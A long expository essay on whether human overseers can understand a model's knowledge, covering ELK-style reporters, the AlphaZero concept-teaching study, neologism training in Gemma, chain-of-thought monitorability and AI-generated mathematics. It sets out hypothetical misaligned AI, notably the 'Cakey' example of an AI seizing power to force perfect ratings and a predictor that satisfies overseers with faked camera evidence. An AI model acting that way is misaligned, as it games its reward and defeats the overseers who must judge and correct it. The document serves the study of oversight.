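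The overseer can now inspect the net's structure and check a proposed correspondence against it, which is some progress. But her feeling that everything fits is weak evidence that the correspondence is right, because one that maps "diamond" to the appearance of a diamond would also fit most of what she knows.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to try. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some proposals contained ideas new to its researchers, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

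Christiano and colleagues also suggest using imitative generalization to find the correspondence itself. The idea depends on penalties such as the one on computation time. A strong enough penalty might force even a bad reporter to translate internally as a shortcut, alongside other tricks. Developers could ask people with AI assistants to do the reporter's job under the same penalty, and search for the notes that help them most. Those notes should include the translation, which people could then use to answer honestly without the other tricks. Christiano and colleagues think the chance of improving the penalties this far is less than half. The notes would also have to be in a form that people could use, which might make them harder to find.

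### Whether people could restate their aims

Even a plan built around learning what a machine knows may include a translation step. Christiano and colleagues describe an imaginary AI called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and receiving scores from 1 to 10. It becomes intelligent enough to seize power and force people to rate every cake 10. To avoid this, developers would leave Cakey untrained and search for instructions that let people, with AI help, make cakes just as good. The best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation". Developers would then have to work out which parts of the simulation correspond to things people care about, such as whether "people" are "alive". They would need to know this before they could score possible futures and train a safer AI on the scores. Christiano and colleagues think finding this correspondence is much of the plan's difficulty. A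 commenter on *Notes on Learning the Prior* similarly sees two remaining routes to safety, one of which needs something like ELK to work so that people can restrict a model to acting on knowledge they can interpret.

Becoming bilingual in Kuhn's sense does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the overseer can sort cases and draw inferences with the new variables. As Sankey argued, she can understand them without translating them. But she still has to approve or reject plans, and she wants the diamond to stay in the vault, so she must be able to tell from the new variables whether it will. She could do this without a translation in Kuhn's strict sense by judging each case as it came, as a bilingual can describe a scene in either language without a manual. But a bilingual learns to do this from scenes she can see, while the overseer sees only a forecast video of each plan, and it may be misleading.

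She might instead give up her old words and state her aims in the new ones, as people can when a theory changes. For example, a ship's surgeon who tries to keep the air below deck from becoming phlogisticated might learn Lavoisier's chemistry, drop the old word, and aim to keep up the supply of oxygen. He doesn't need a translation of "phlogiston" to do this. But he chooses oxygen because he wants the sailors to live and can see that they do better when they have enough of it. The words "sailor" and "alive" belong to both vocabularies, so he can check his new aim against his old purpose.

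Human theories usually share many such words with each other, but a machine's model may not share enough of them with ours. In the vault example, the overseer and the predictor have the videos and the actions in common, but they may share nothing else that the overseer could use to check a restated aim.

Christiano and colleagues recount that Christiano became interested in this problem by a similar route. He had considered learning what an AI knows instead of training the AI itself. But the AI might care about something simple in its own model, such as what its sensors will show. People who had that model could then neither use it productively nor tell whether the AI's proposed actions were dangerous. An overseer who restated "keep the diamond safe" in terms of such a model might end up asking for a video of a diamond.

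The overseer might also acquire aims that only the new vocabulary can express. People come to value things they once had no word for, and this need not be bad. Christiano and colleagues suggest an orderly way for it to happen. Someone today may lack the concepts to decide whether an alien form of life has moral value. But she can compare possible versions of herself a day from now and choose the one she would most trust to make decisions, preferring, for example, one who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. That version then chooses her own successor in the same way, and eventually someone in the sequence may understand enough to judge the distant future. Small errors could accumulate and lead to a bad outcome, though Christiano and colleagues think people take a similar risk in ordinary life.

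This would let people develop new aims without first translating them into today's language. Each choice, however, depends on ordinary facts about a predicted person, such as whether she is alive and whether she really is as she appears on camera. The person choosing needs a reporter that gives these facts in words the chooser already understands. Lexicon learning can therefore reduce an overseer's need for translation but does not remove it. She can give up "phlogiston", and perhaps many other words, as long as she has a reliable translation into the few words she uses to decide whether the new aims are acceptable.

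Scientists often maintain this connection as they go. When people learn that a diamond is an arrangement of carbon atoms, they learn at the same time how this description relates to the old one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that tracking the connection this way could make science more efficient than gradient descent when the mismatch is a clean difference in physics. A search that goes straight to the best predictive model skips the intermediate steps, so people would have to work out the connection afterwards.

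## Teaching people single machine concepts: the chess study and invented words

People might find it easier to learn a machine's concepts one at a time, connecting each to what they already know, than to learn its whole model of the world. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the number of puzzles each player solved.

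Chess suits such an experiment. People have studied it for centuries, so their games are a good record of what they know, and a player who has learned something useful should find better moves. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that a statistical model can recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues therefore had to pick out the concepts people lacked without knowing in advance what they were.

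### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves are promising. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the continuation it rates best.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in one layer of the network. They write this direction as a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each number in the layer's activation, z. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the matching numbers in v and z and add the results, which gives the sum v · z.

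They find a direction by comparing the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it considered. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the worse line, they look for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small tends to make most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. (Something must also rule out a v made up entirely of zeros, for instance a requirement that the left side exceed the right by at least 1.)

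Suppose a layer has only three numbers and each line is two moves long. After the first move, the activation is (3, 1, 5) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 5) in the worse one. After the second move, the activations are (4, 2, 5) and (2, 0, 5), respectively. Only the first number is higher in the chosen line after both moves. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), so the candidate concept is whatever the first number measures.

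When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also add worse lines that branch off later in the chosen continuation. Each line adds conditions that v must meet, which makes it less likely that v is noise or a mixture of several concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss any concept that the network does not represent as a single direction.

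### Choosing what to teach

Most of the directions found this way either represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find more that were new and general, the researchers searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the ideas behind such moves had probably appeared late in training. They also focused on two late layers of the network. In one of these layers, activations varied in 7,857 independent directions for grandmaster games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's own games, a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games do not.

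They then tested whether another AI could learn each concept. For each direction v, they collected further positions as examples of the concept. In these positions, which they call prototypes, v favoured AlphaZero's chosen line over a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the finished program's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

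The last filter was for novelty. Take the k main directions in which activations vary across human games, u₁ʰ to uₖʰ, and the k main directions for AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ to uₖᵃ. The novelty score compares how well each set can rebuild v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The researchers chose the weights β and γ to make each error as small as possible. A positive score means that the concept can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

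The score measures what appears in human games, which may differ from what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a concept that passes the filter may still be translatable in Kuhn's sense. The teaching test also favors concepts that are easy to teach. An experimenter can drop the harder ones, but an overseer has to understand any concept that the plan she is judging relies on.

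### Four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never named or described a concept, so the players had only the examples to learn from.

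| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in total before the lesson and 24 afterwards. The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 matches both the 6% gain printed beside it and the 44% in the 2023 version.

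If a player had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle, which is the average over both phases, scores on two sets of twelve would typically differ by about two through luck alone. The gains of one, two and three puzzles are therefore unremarkable individually. The combined gain of 11 is harder to explain by luck, but the evidence is weaker than the journal version suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so with a total gain of 11 the standard error must be at least about 0.3.

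Even if the improvement is real, something other than the concepts might explain it. Schut and colleagues mention priming, meaning that a player who has seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might simply search harder for strange moves. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for unobvious ideas all the time, but the study had no control group to test it. The experiment with the AI student did have a comparison, and training on one concept's prototypes also improved the student's choices in random positions. The grandmasters' gains might be just as general. World champions are too scarce to make a control group easy to recruit, but each player could have served as their own control by also solving puzzles for an unstudied concept before and after the lesson.

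The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any of the players, so its choice is usually good evidence of the best move, but some positions have several good moves. Schut and colleagues discuss one such puzzle in the 2023 version. They also marked an answer wrong when the player mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. These problems affected both phases, so they don't obviously inflate the gain, but they do mean that the experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero. Someone who had merely picked up AlphaZero's style could score well, while an overseer needs to understand a plan well enough to reject it.

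### One concept learned and others missed

One of the concepts illustrates what the players were learning. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack Black's position, and retreated to the grandmaster's square only after a pawn drove it away. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White comes out better because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost.

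In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but admit that it is hard to see exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

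This resembles Kuhn's mechanics classroom, and the grandmasters may even have begun to use a concept that its discoverers cannot state properly. But Kuhn's teacher also presents similar-looking situations where the word does not apply. The grandmasters saw no such situations, and every puzzle in the final phase was an example of a concept they had studied, so they never had to decide whether a concept applied. A player who tried a surprising sacrifice in every position might have done well in the experiment but lost games by doing the same elsewhere.

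The 2023 version also describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. The researchers taught each concept to only one player, with about four examples and four test puzzles, so it is hard to tell why a lesson failed. The concept may have been too foreign, the examples too few or the test puzzles harder than the first set. Another player might have learned it easily. Schut and colleagues suggest letting learners try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would help here. The researchers could see the failure because they knew which move counted as correct, but an overseer who had misunderstood a concept might not find out until she approved a bad plan.

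The players also had more in common with AlphaZero than an overseer may have with a model. They could see the whole board, knew every rule, and had the same goal as AlphaZero. They could follow a strange continuation to the end and see for themselves that White stood better. The overseer in the vault example can't check the outcome this way when the camera may be misleading her.

### Giving the concept a name

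The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they learned. They could use an idea at the board, but they couldn't easily mention it to a colleague or ask AlphaZero for another example. Chess players normally have names for such ideas. A "fork", for instance, is a move in which one piece attacks two others at once. Hewitt and colleagues think people will need a similar vocabulary for machine concepts, and that developing it is the way to understand AI systems.

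Their proposal is a middle course between translation and learning a whole new language. People add a word for a concept that either they or the machine lacks and leave the rest of the language as it is. English speakers recently added "doomscrolling" in a similar way, because they had a use for it, and their existing words kept their meanings. People can then use the new word in ordinary sentences, where they can negate it, qualify it and combine it with other words.

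Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words describe things at a useful level of detail. A full account of a network's calculations is too detailed to apply to more than a few cases, while a test of its outputs gives little information about how it will behave elsewhere. Speakers drop words that are too specific to be useful or too general to be informative. Researchers could select terms for a model's concepts in the same way, keeping those that help them predict or control the model.

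A new word may also keep readers from assuming that a network's category matches their own. OpenAI researchers found a single number in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron", a name that encourages this assumption. If readers called it sentiment-M, with M for machine, they would remember that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Similarly, if an overseer gave an unfamiliar name to the vault category that includes good fakes, they would be less likely to read it as "diamond present".

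Hewitt and colleagues recognise that naming a concept is easier than understanding it. Cappelen and Dever's word "gloobish" was available immediately but almost useless, because it named a concept people didn't understand. Hewitt and colleagues say a good new word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it with help. They cite the chess study as an example, since champions were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas.

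### Training a word into a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words of this sort to a language model. A model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and gave it the embedding of an ordinary word such as "single" as a starting point.

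They then trained it on examples. Each example contained a question, followed by a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new token in place of the mark. It also contained an answer that fitted the concept and one that did not, usually the model's normal answer. If e is the new embedding, training looks for the e that minimises

average of L(question, fitting answer, normal answer; e)

where L is lower when the fitting answer becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to the normal one. Training changes e and nothing else. The rest of the model is frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

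The researchers did this for seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each, and tested the words on 100 new questions. They measured success as the share of a gap that the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The trained word brought answers down to about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. A score above 100% means the answers went further in the intended direction than the training examples did.

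On average the seven words closed 92% of the gap. Most closed nearly all of it, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. The words worked less well outside the sentence used to train them. For five of the concepts, the researchers compared words trained with one form of request with words trained with several, including negative ones such as "not ~". When the wording of the test varied, the words trained with one form closed 75% of the gap, and those trained with several closed 96%.

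The alternative to training is to define the word with ten examples in the prompt. This worked poorly for Gemma, which closed 46% of the gap on the same five concepts, but the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 96% and 86%. Like the grandmasters, the stronger models could learn a concept from a few examples.

### Asking the model what the word means

Training a new word produces a list of numbers that readers can't interpret. Hewitt and colleagues therefore prompted the model, Gemma, to explain the word in English, which they call self-verbalization. The training data contained answers that fitted each concept but no descriptions of the concepts. Even so, for the word trained to produce wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

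A description like this could be made up, so the researchers checked it with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with the description and measures whether the model's answers change in the same way. They tried single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn the replies into one instruction.

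| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words themselves, but their average is slightly inflated because scores above 100% offset failures elsewhere. With scores capped at 100%, the long descriptions would average 78% and the new words 90%. The descriptions' score also reflects more than Gemma's ability to describe a word, because Gemini's input included Gemma's replies, which sometimes displayed the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that in the case of "like", Gemini picked up on Gemma's frequent use of the word.

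A description can also pass the test and be wrong. The researchers created the wrong-answer examples by asking a strong model for answers that were factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. Gemini's instruction was to be confused or unhelpful, to give a random word or string of characters, and perhaps to make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, because a judge that rates answers for wrongness will give gibberish a high mark. But a person who learned the word from this instruction would expect nonsense and might miss a fluent, plausible falsehood. Plug-in evaluation checks whether a description has the same effect as the word on the researchers' chosen measure, and two quite different concepts can have that effect.

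Gemma's synonyms for the new words show another problem. The researchers started training the words for long, short and single-sentence answers from the embedding of "accurate", and the other four from that of "single". For the short-answer word, Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For the word that made it say "like", it offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". For the wrong-answer word, it offered "small" and "tiny". Many of these synonyms seem to describe the starting word better than the concept. If so, Gemma's descriptions of the new words partly reflected their starting embeddings.

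### The case of "lack"

A model's synonym for an invented word can change its answers even if the synonym seems odd to people. In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained for single-sentence answers. Gemma's reply wrongly defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms. "Lack" seemed to the researchers barely related to single sentences. But when they asked the original model for "a lack answer", its answers became much shorter. A tiramisu recipe in this style named a few ingredients and added "Repeat." The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples.

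Hewitt and colleagues then tried the phrase on Gemini-2.5-Flash, to which they had not added the new word. The median length of its answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. They therefore count "lack" as a machine-only synonym for brevity. In another example, a request for an "unrivaled" answer led Gemma to flatter the user, though it closed only 25% of the gap.

The transfer to Gemini makes it less likely that "lack" was a quirk of one small model. But Google makes both models and may have trained them in similar ways, so we don't know how widespread the connection is. Nobody tested the word on people, who might eventually guess that "a lack answer" means a very brief one.

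The case shows that a plain-English description can mislead overseers even after it passes a test of its effect on the model. "Lack" is an ordinary word, and the model offered it sincerely as far as anyone can tell, but a person who read it as an explanation of the new word would have misunderstood the new word. Plug-in evaluation measures a description's effect on a model. To find out whether it helps a person understand the concept, researchers would have to give people the description and see whether they could predict the model's answers, or pick out the answers that fit the concept from a mixed set.

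### Whose concepts the words express

Nearly all of these words stand for concepts that people chose. The researchers produced the examples of short answers with the instruction "Be as concise as possible", so they could already express the concept in English. They also trained words for five topics, such as references to islands or to payments, from AxBench, a set of tests for controlling language models. On four of the five, the word did about as well as a plain description of the topic or better. These experiments show that a model can learn a human concept as a new word, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concept that way.

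The earlier paper by Hewitt and colleagues includes one attempt in the other direction. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word was meant to capture what Gemma counted as a good answer. When they used it to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, the reply was effusive. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, Gemma refused to help, as though the recipe might be dangerous. The answers Gemma had scored lowest were often refusals, so readers could learn something about its preferences from these examples.

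Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, over 50 samples of each. The difference is in the right direction but small, perhaps because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. No one tested human learning, as the chess study did, by checking whether people who had read the examples could tell which of two new answers Gemma would prefer.

The neologism researchers' other machine-defined concept is more abstract. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no name for this property and would find it hard to judge by reading. The learner was again Gemma, and 67% of its answers had the property when the prompt used the trained word, against 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

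Gemma can read a new word but cannot write it, because the researchers left its output vocabulary unchanged. An overseer could use the word in a question and study the reply, but she would never see the model use it unprompted, and people learn much of their own language by hearing others use words. A model that could use its new words freely might be able to teach them in conversation, though the learner would then depend on the model's honesty.

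### Whether one word can be added alone

Kuhn's account of learning suggests that a single word may not be enough to teach a machine concept, since on his account students have to learn "force" and "mass" together. The no-overlap principle is another obstacle, since people who adopt a new kind term that cuts across existing kinds have to revise those kinds.

Most of the words trained into Gemma avoid these difficulties because they describe features of an answer rather than sort things into kinds. An answer can be both short and flattering without any conflict between the two descriptions. "Doomscrolling" is easy to learn for a similar reason. Anyone who knows what scrolling is and has read bad news late at night can learn the word from one sentence. Such words save time by shortening what English could already express.

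Freezing the model may also make adding one word look easier than it would be for a person. Training found a list of numbers that the existing network already responded to correctly. When the concept comes from the machine, the machine already has everything the concept depends on, and the word only has to point to it. A person who learns the same word may have none of the related concepts. If Lavoisier had known nothing about the older chemistry, he would have had to learn the rest of it before he could use the word "phlogiston".

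One experiment hints that related words are easier to learn together. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on three words at once, which stood for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability. Many examples fitted more than one description. Training had made much less progress when the researchers tried the word for probable answers alone, and they suspect that Gemma learned part of its meaning from short answers that were also probable. On requests for all three features together, the trained words scored 0.48 out of 1 on a combined measure, compared with 0.39 for examples in the prompt. These words are far less dependent on one another than Kuhn's interdefined terms, since "short" can be explained without mentioning probability. But the same procedure could in principle train a set of words that do depend on one another.

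The chess concepts may come in such sets. Schut and colleagues fitted a graph linking one of their concepts to ideas with human labels, and found connections to "space" (how much of the board a player controls) and "recapture". These links give a learner somewhere to start. However, the researchers also think AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and switches play more quickly from one side of the board to the other. A player may have to revise their idea of what a queen is worth before they can fully understand a plan that gives one up for a lasting advantage. They would then be learning a new concept and adjusting several old ones at the same time.

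Schut and colleagues searched for one concept at a time. They note that a single plan may involve several concepts, and they leave the relations between them to future work. If some of AlphaZero's concepts depend on one another, as "mass" and "force" do, a lesson on one may fail because the learner lacks the others. This might have happened with some of the five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve. Researchers could test this by teaching several players the same concept, both on its own and together with others from the same plans.

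## What each goal costs in time, people and computation

If machine concepts have to be learned in sets, an overseer who needs one concept may have to learn the whole set. Translation would spare her that work, but it requires resources of its own.

| Cost | Translation | Lexicon learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Training a reporter | Finding concepts and examples, and running the model for practice |
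| People's time in advance | Preparing questions with known answers | Hours per concept, for each person |
| People's time per plan | Reading and checking the answers | Judging the plan with the learned concepts |
| When the model changes | Train a new reporter, but keep most of the questions | Relearn whatever changed |
| Performance | Whatever the model loses by having to be legible | None directly, though overseers may reject good plans that they have not learned to judge |

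Translation requires more human effort as the number of plans and questions grows, while lexicon learning requires more effort as the number of concepts, overseers and new models grows.

### Paying for a reporter

Current reporters take a lot of computation but little human labour. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples, many of them generated by language models or cut automatically from ordinary text. A new model has new activations, so it needs a new reporter. The questions can be reused, because "Is the diamond in the vault?" means the same thing whichever model is guarding it.

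Checking the answers takes people's time. If a reporter answers 30 questions about each plan and an overseer spends two minutes on each answer, one plan takes an hour to check, and 100 plans a week need two and a half full-time people. Two minutes is probably optimistic with tools as unreliable as the current oracles. Another AI system could pick out the answers that deserve attention, but then the overseer has to trust that system too.

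Making a model readable may also make it perform less well. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) studies this trade-off in classical planning programs, which search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. A plan is legible if an observer can work out the goal from the actions. For instance, a rescue robot might take a longer corridor because the short one leads to two rooms and its human commander could not tell which it was heading for. Across several planning problems, legible plans were less efficient than the optimal ones. How much less depended heavily on the problem and on what the planner assumed about the observer, so the result gives no general figure that could be applied to neural networks.

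For language models, researchers have mostly measured legibility itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning separately for legibility (whether a typical person can follow it unaided) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). Reasoning written in a language the reader doesn't know could score zero for legibility but full marks for coverage. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) penalizes length, repetition and backtracking, because long-winded text hampers weaker models that do oversight and tires human readers. It also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a half-finished piece of reasoning. Developers who want both legibility and coverage face a trade-off, because writing out every step improves coverage but makes the text longer.

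Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but it used more computation overall. This approach would probably count as competitive in Christiano and colleagues' sense if it used 10% more computation, but it would not if it used ten times as much.

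### Two hundred concepts every seven weeks

Nobody has a good estimate of how many machine concepts an overseer would need, or how long each would take to learn. The numbers here are invented to show how the cost behaves. Suppose she needs 200 concepts and each takes ten hours:

200 × 10 = 2,000 hours

That is 50 weeks of full-time study. Suppose also that a new model replaces the old one every seven weeks, and that she then has to relearn half the concepts:

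0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 hours of relearning, against 7 × 40 = 280 working hours

She falls further behind with every new model. She could keep up only if no more than 14% of the concepts changed each time, and even then she would have no time left for oversight.

The seven weeks come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines models' scores on many tests into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it put the median time a model led this index at about seven weeks. This is only a rough proxy for how often an overseer would have to start again. She may keep overseeing the same model long after another company's model takes the lead. A new leader may also be a further-trained version of an old one, with most of its concepts intact. But a developer can also change a model's internals without releasing anything that appears on the index, so she might have to start again more often than the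 index suggests. If her model changed once a year, she could do the 1,000 hours of relearning in 25 weeks and have about half the year left for her job.

The figure of one half is arbitrary, but it matters a lot. A concept that tracks something real in the world, as "oxygen" did, will probably be useful to the next model too, while a category that reflects how one network organises its calculations may disappear when developers train another. Ideally, an overseer would learn the durable concepts first, but she may not know which they are until the model changes.

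Dividing the work saves a great deal of time, but only if people can learn the concepts separately, and on Kuhn's account they often can't. If they can, each of 20 specialists learns ten concepts in 100 hours and spends 50 hours relearning every seven weeks. Suppose instead that the 200 concepts come in 20 sets of ten, and that a change to one concept means relearning its whole set. Each specialist can still take one set, but if half the concepts change at random, the chance that a given set has no changes is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly every specialist would have to relearn all ten concepts, which takes 100 hours instead of 50. If all 200 concepts formed one set, each specialist would need the full 2,000 hours, and dividing the work would save nothing.

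Plans will also combine concepts from different specialists' areas. If a plan relies on five concepts drawn at random from the 200, judging it takes between four and five specialists on average. Those specialists would have to understand one another well enough to see how the concepts fit together.

### What Go players learned

Go players have had about ten years to learn from programs that play better than they do. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. By this measure, the quality of play improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also tried more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than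 new moves had been before.

Choi and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied about 750,000 professional moves from before and after a strong program became publicly available. Players improved most early in the game, when outcomes are hardest to calculate, and young players improved more than older ones.

A whole profession can learn from a superhuman system within a few years, as Go players did from 2016 to 2021. But those five years contain about 37 periods of seven weeks, and Go players had advantages that an overseer would lack. Many study the game for a living, and they could practise against the programs whenever they liked. The rules also stayed the same, so a good idea learned from one program was still good when a stronger one came out. An overseer has to learn about a particular model as well as the world it models, while Go players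 only had to learn about Go.

The studies measured moves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from new concepts. A professional could improve by memorising a program's most common openings without understanding why they work. The large gains early in the game are consistent with memorisation, since openings are the easiest part to memorise. Memorisation would be enough to win games, but an overseer who had memorised a model's most common plans would be no better at rejecting a bad one.

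### What mathematicians are doing with 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Some manuscripts are 170–200 pages long. If one specialist needed a month to understand each family, all 372 would take 31 years of work.

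Machines can do a growing part of the checking. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts years. In September, Anthropic's agents did it for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the same job took 30 hours. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the October results.

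On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Nobody had to read the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers confirmed that the proof was valid.

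This is about as little work as an overseer could do to get a trustworthy answer. People asked a question in their own concepts, and a machine independent of Claude checked the answer. But that depended on a precise, agreed statement and an independent checker. The owner of the vault has neither, because nobody has written a vetted formal definition of "the diamond is safe" that applies to the real world, and the reporter's answer does not come with a proof.

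Understanding the proof will take longer. Hadari and Koberda (2026) write in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that certification gave mathematicians good public grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead. Some of the proof's length is padding, and one team compressed its 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. At ten seconds a line, the shorter version would still take more than five working weeks to read, and someone who had read every line might still not understand the argument.

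*A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) describes the same imbalance on a small scale. In a couple of nights, agents formalised an entire bachelor's thesis and, in parallel, part of a research paper, but the people involved had not yet audited the result in detail. Formalising now takes little effort, but checking whether a formal statement matches what was intended, and understanding why a result matters, have not become easier at the same rate.

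Even matching a readable text to its formal proof can take expert work. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came as a paper and as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The code passing Lean's checks would therefore not show that the paper's argument is correct.

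Within weeks of the October release, mathematicians were holding seminars on individual results, writing their own explanations and looking for generalisations, but progress was uneven. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Roman Sauer, however, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

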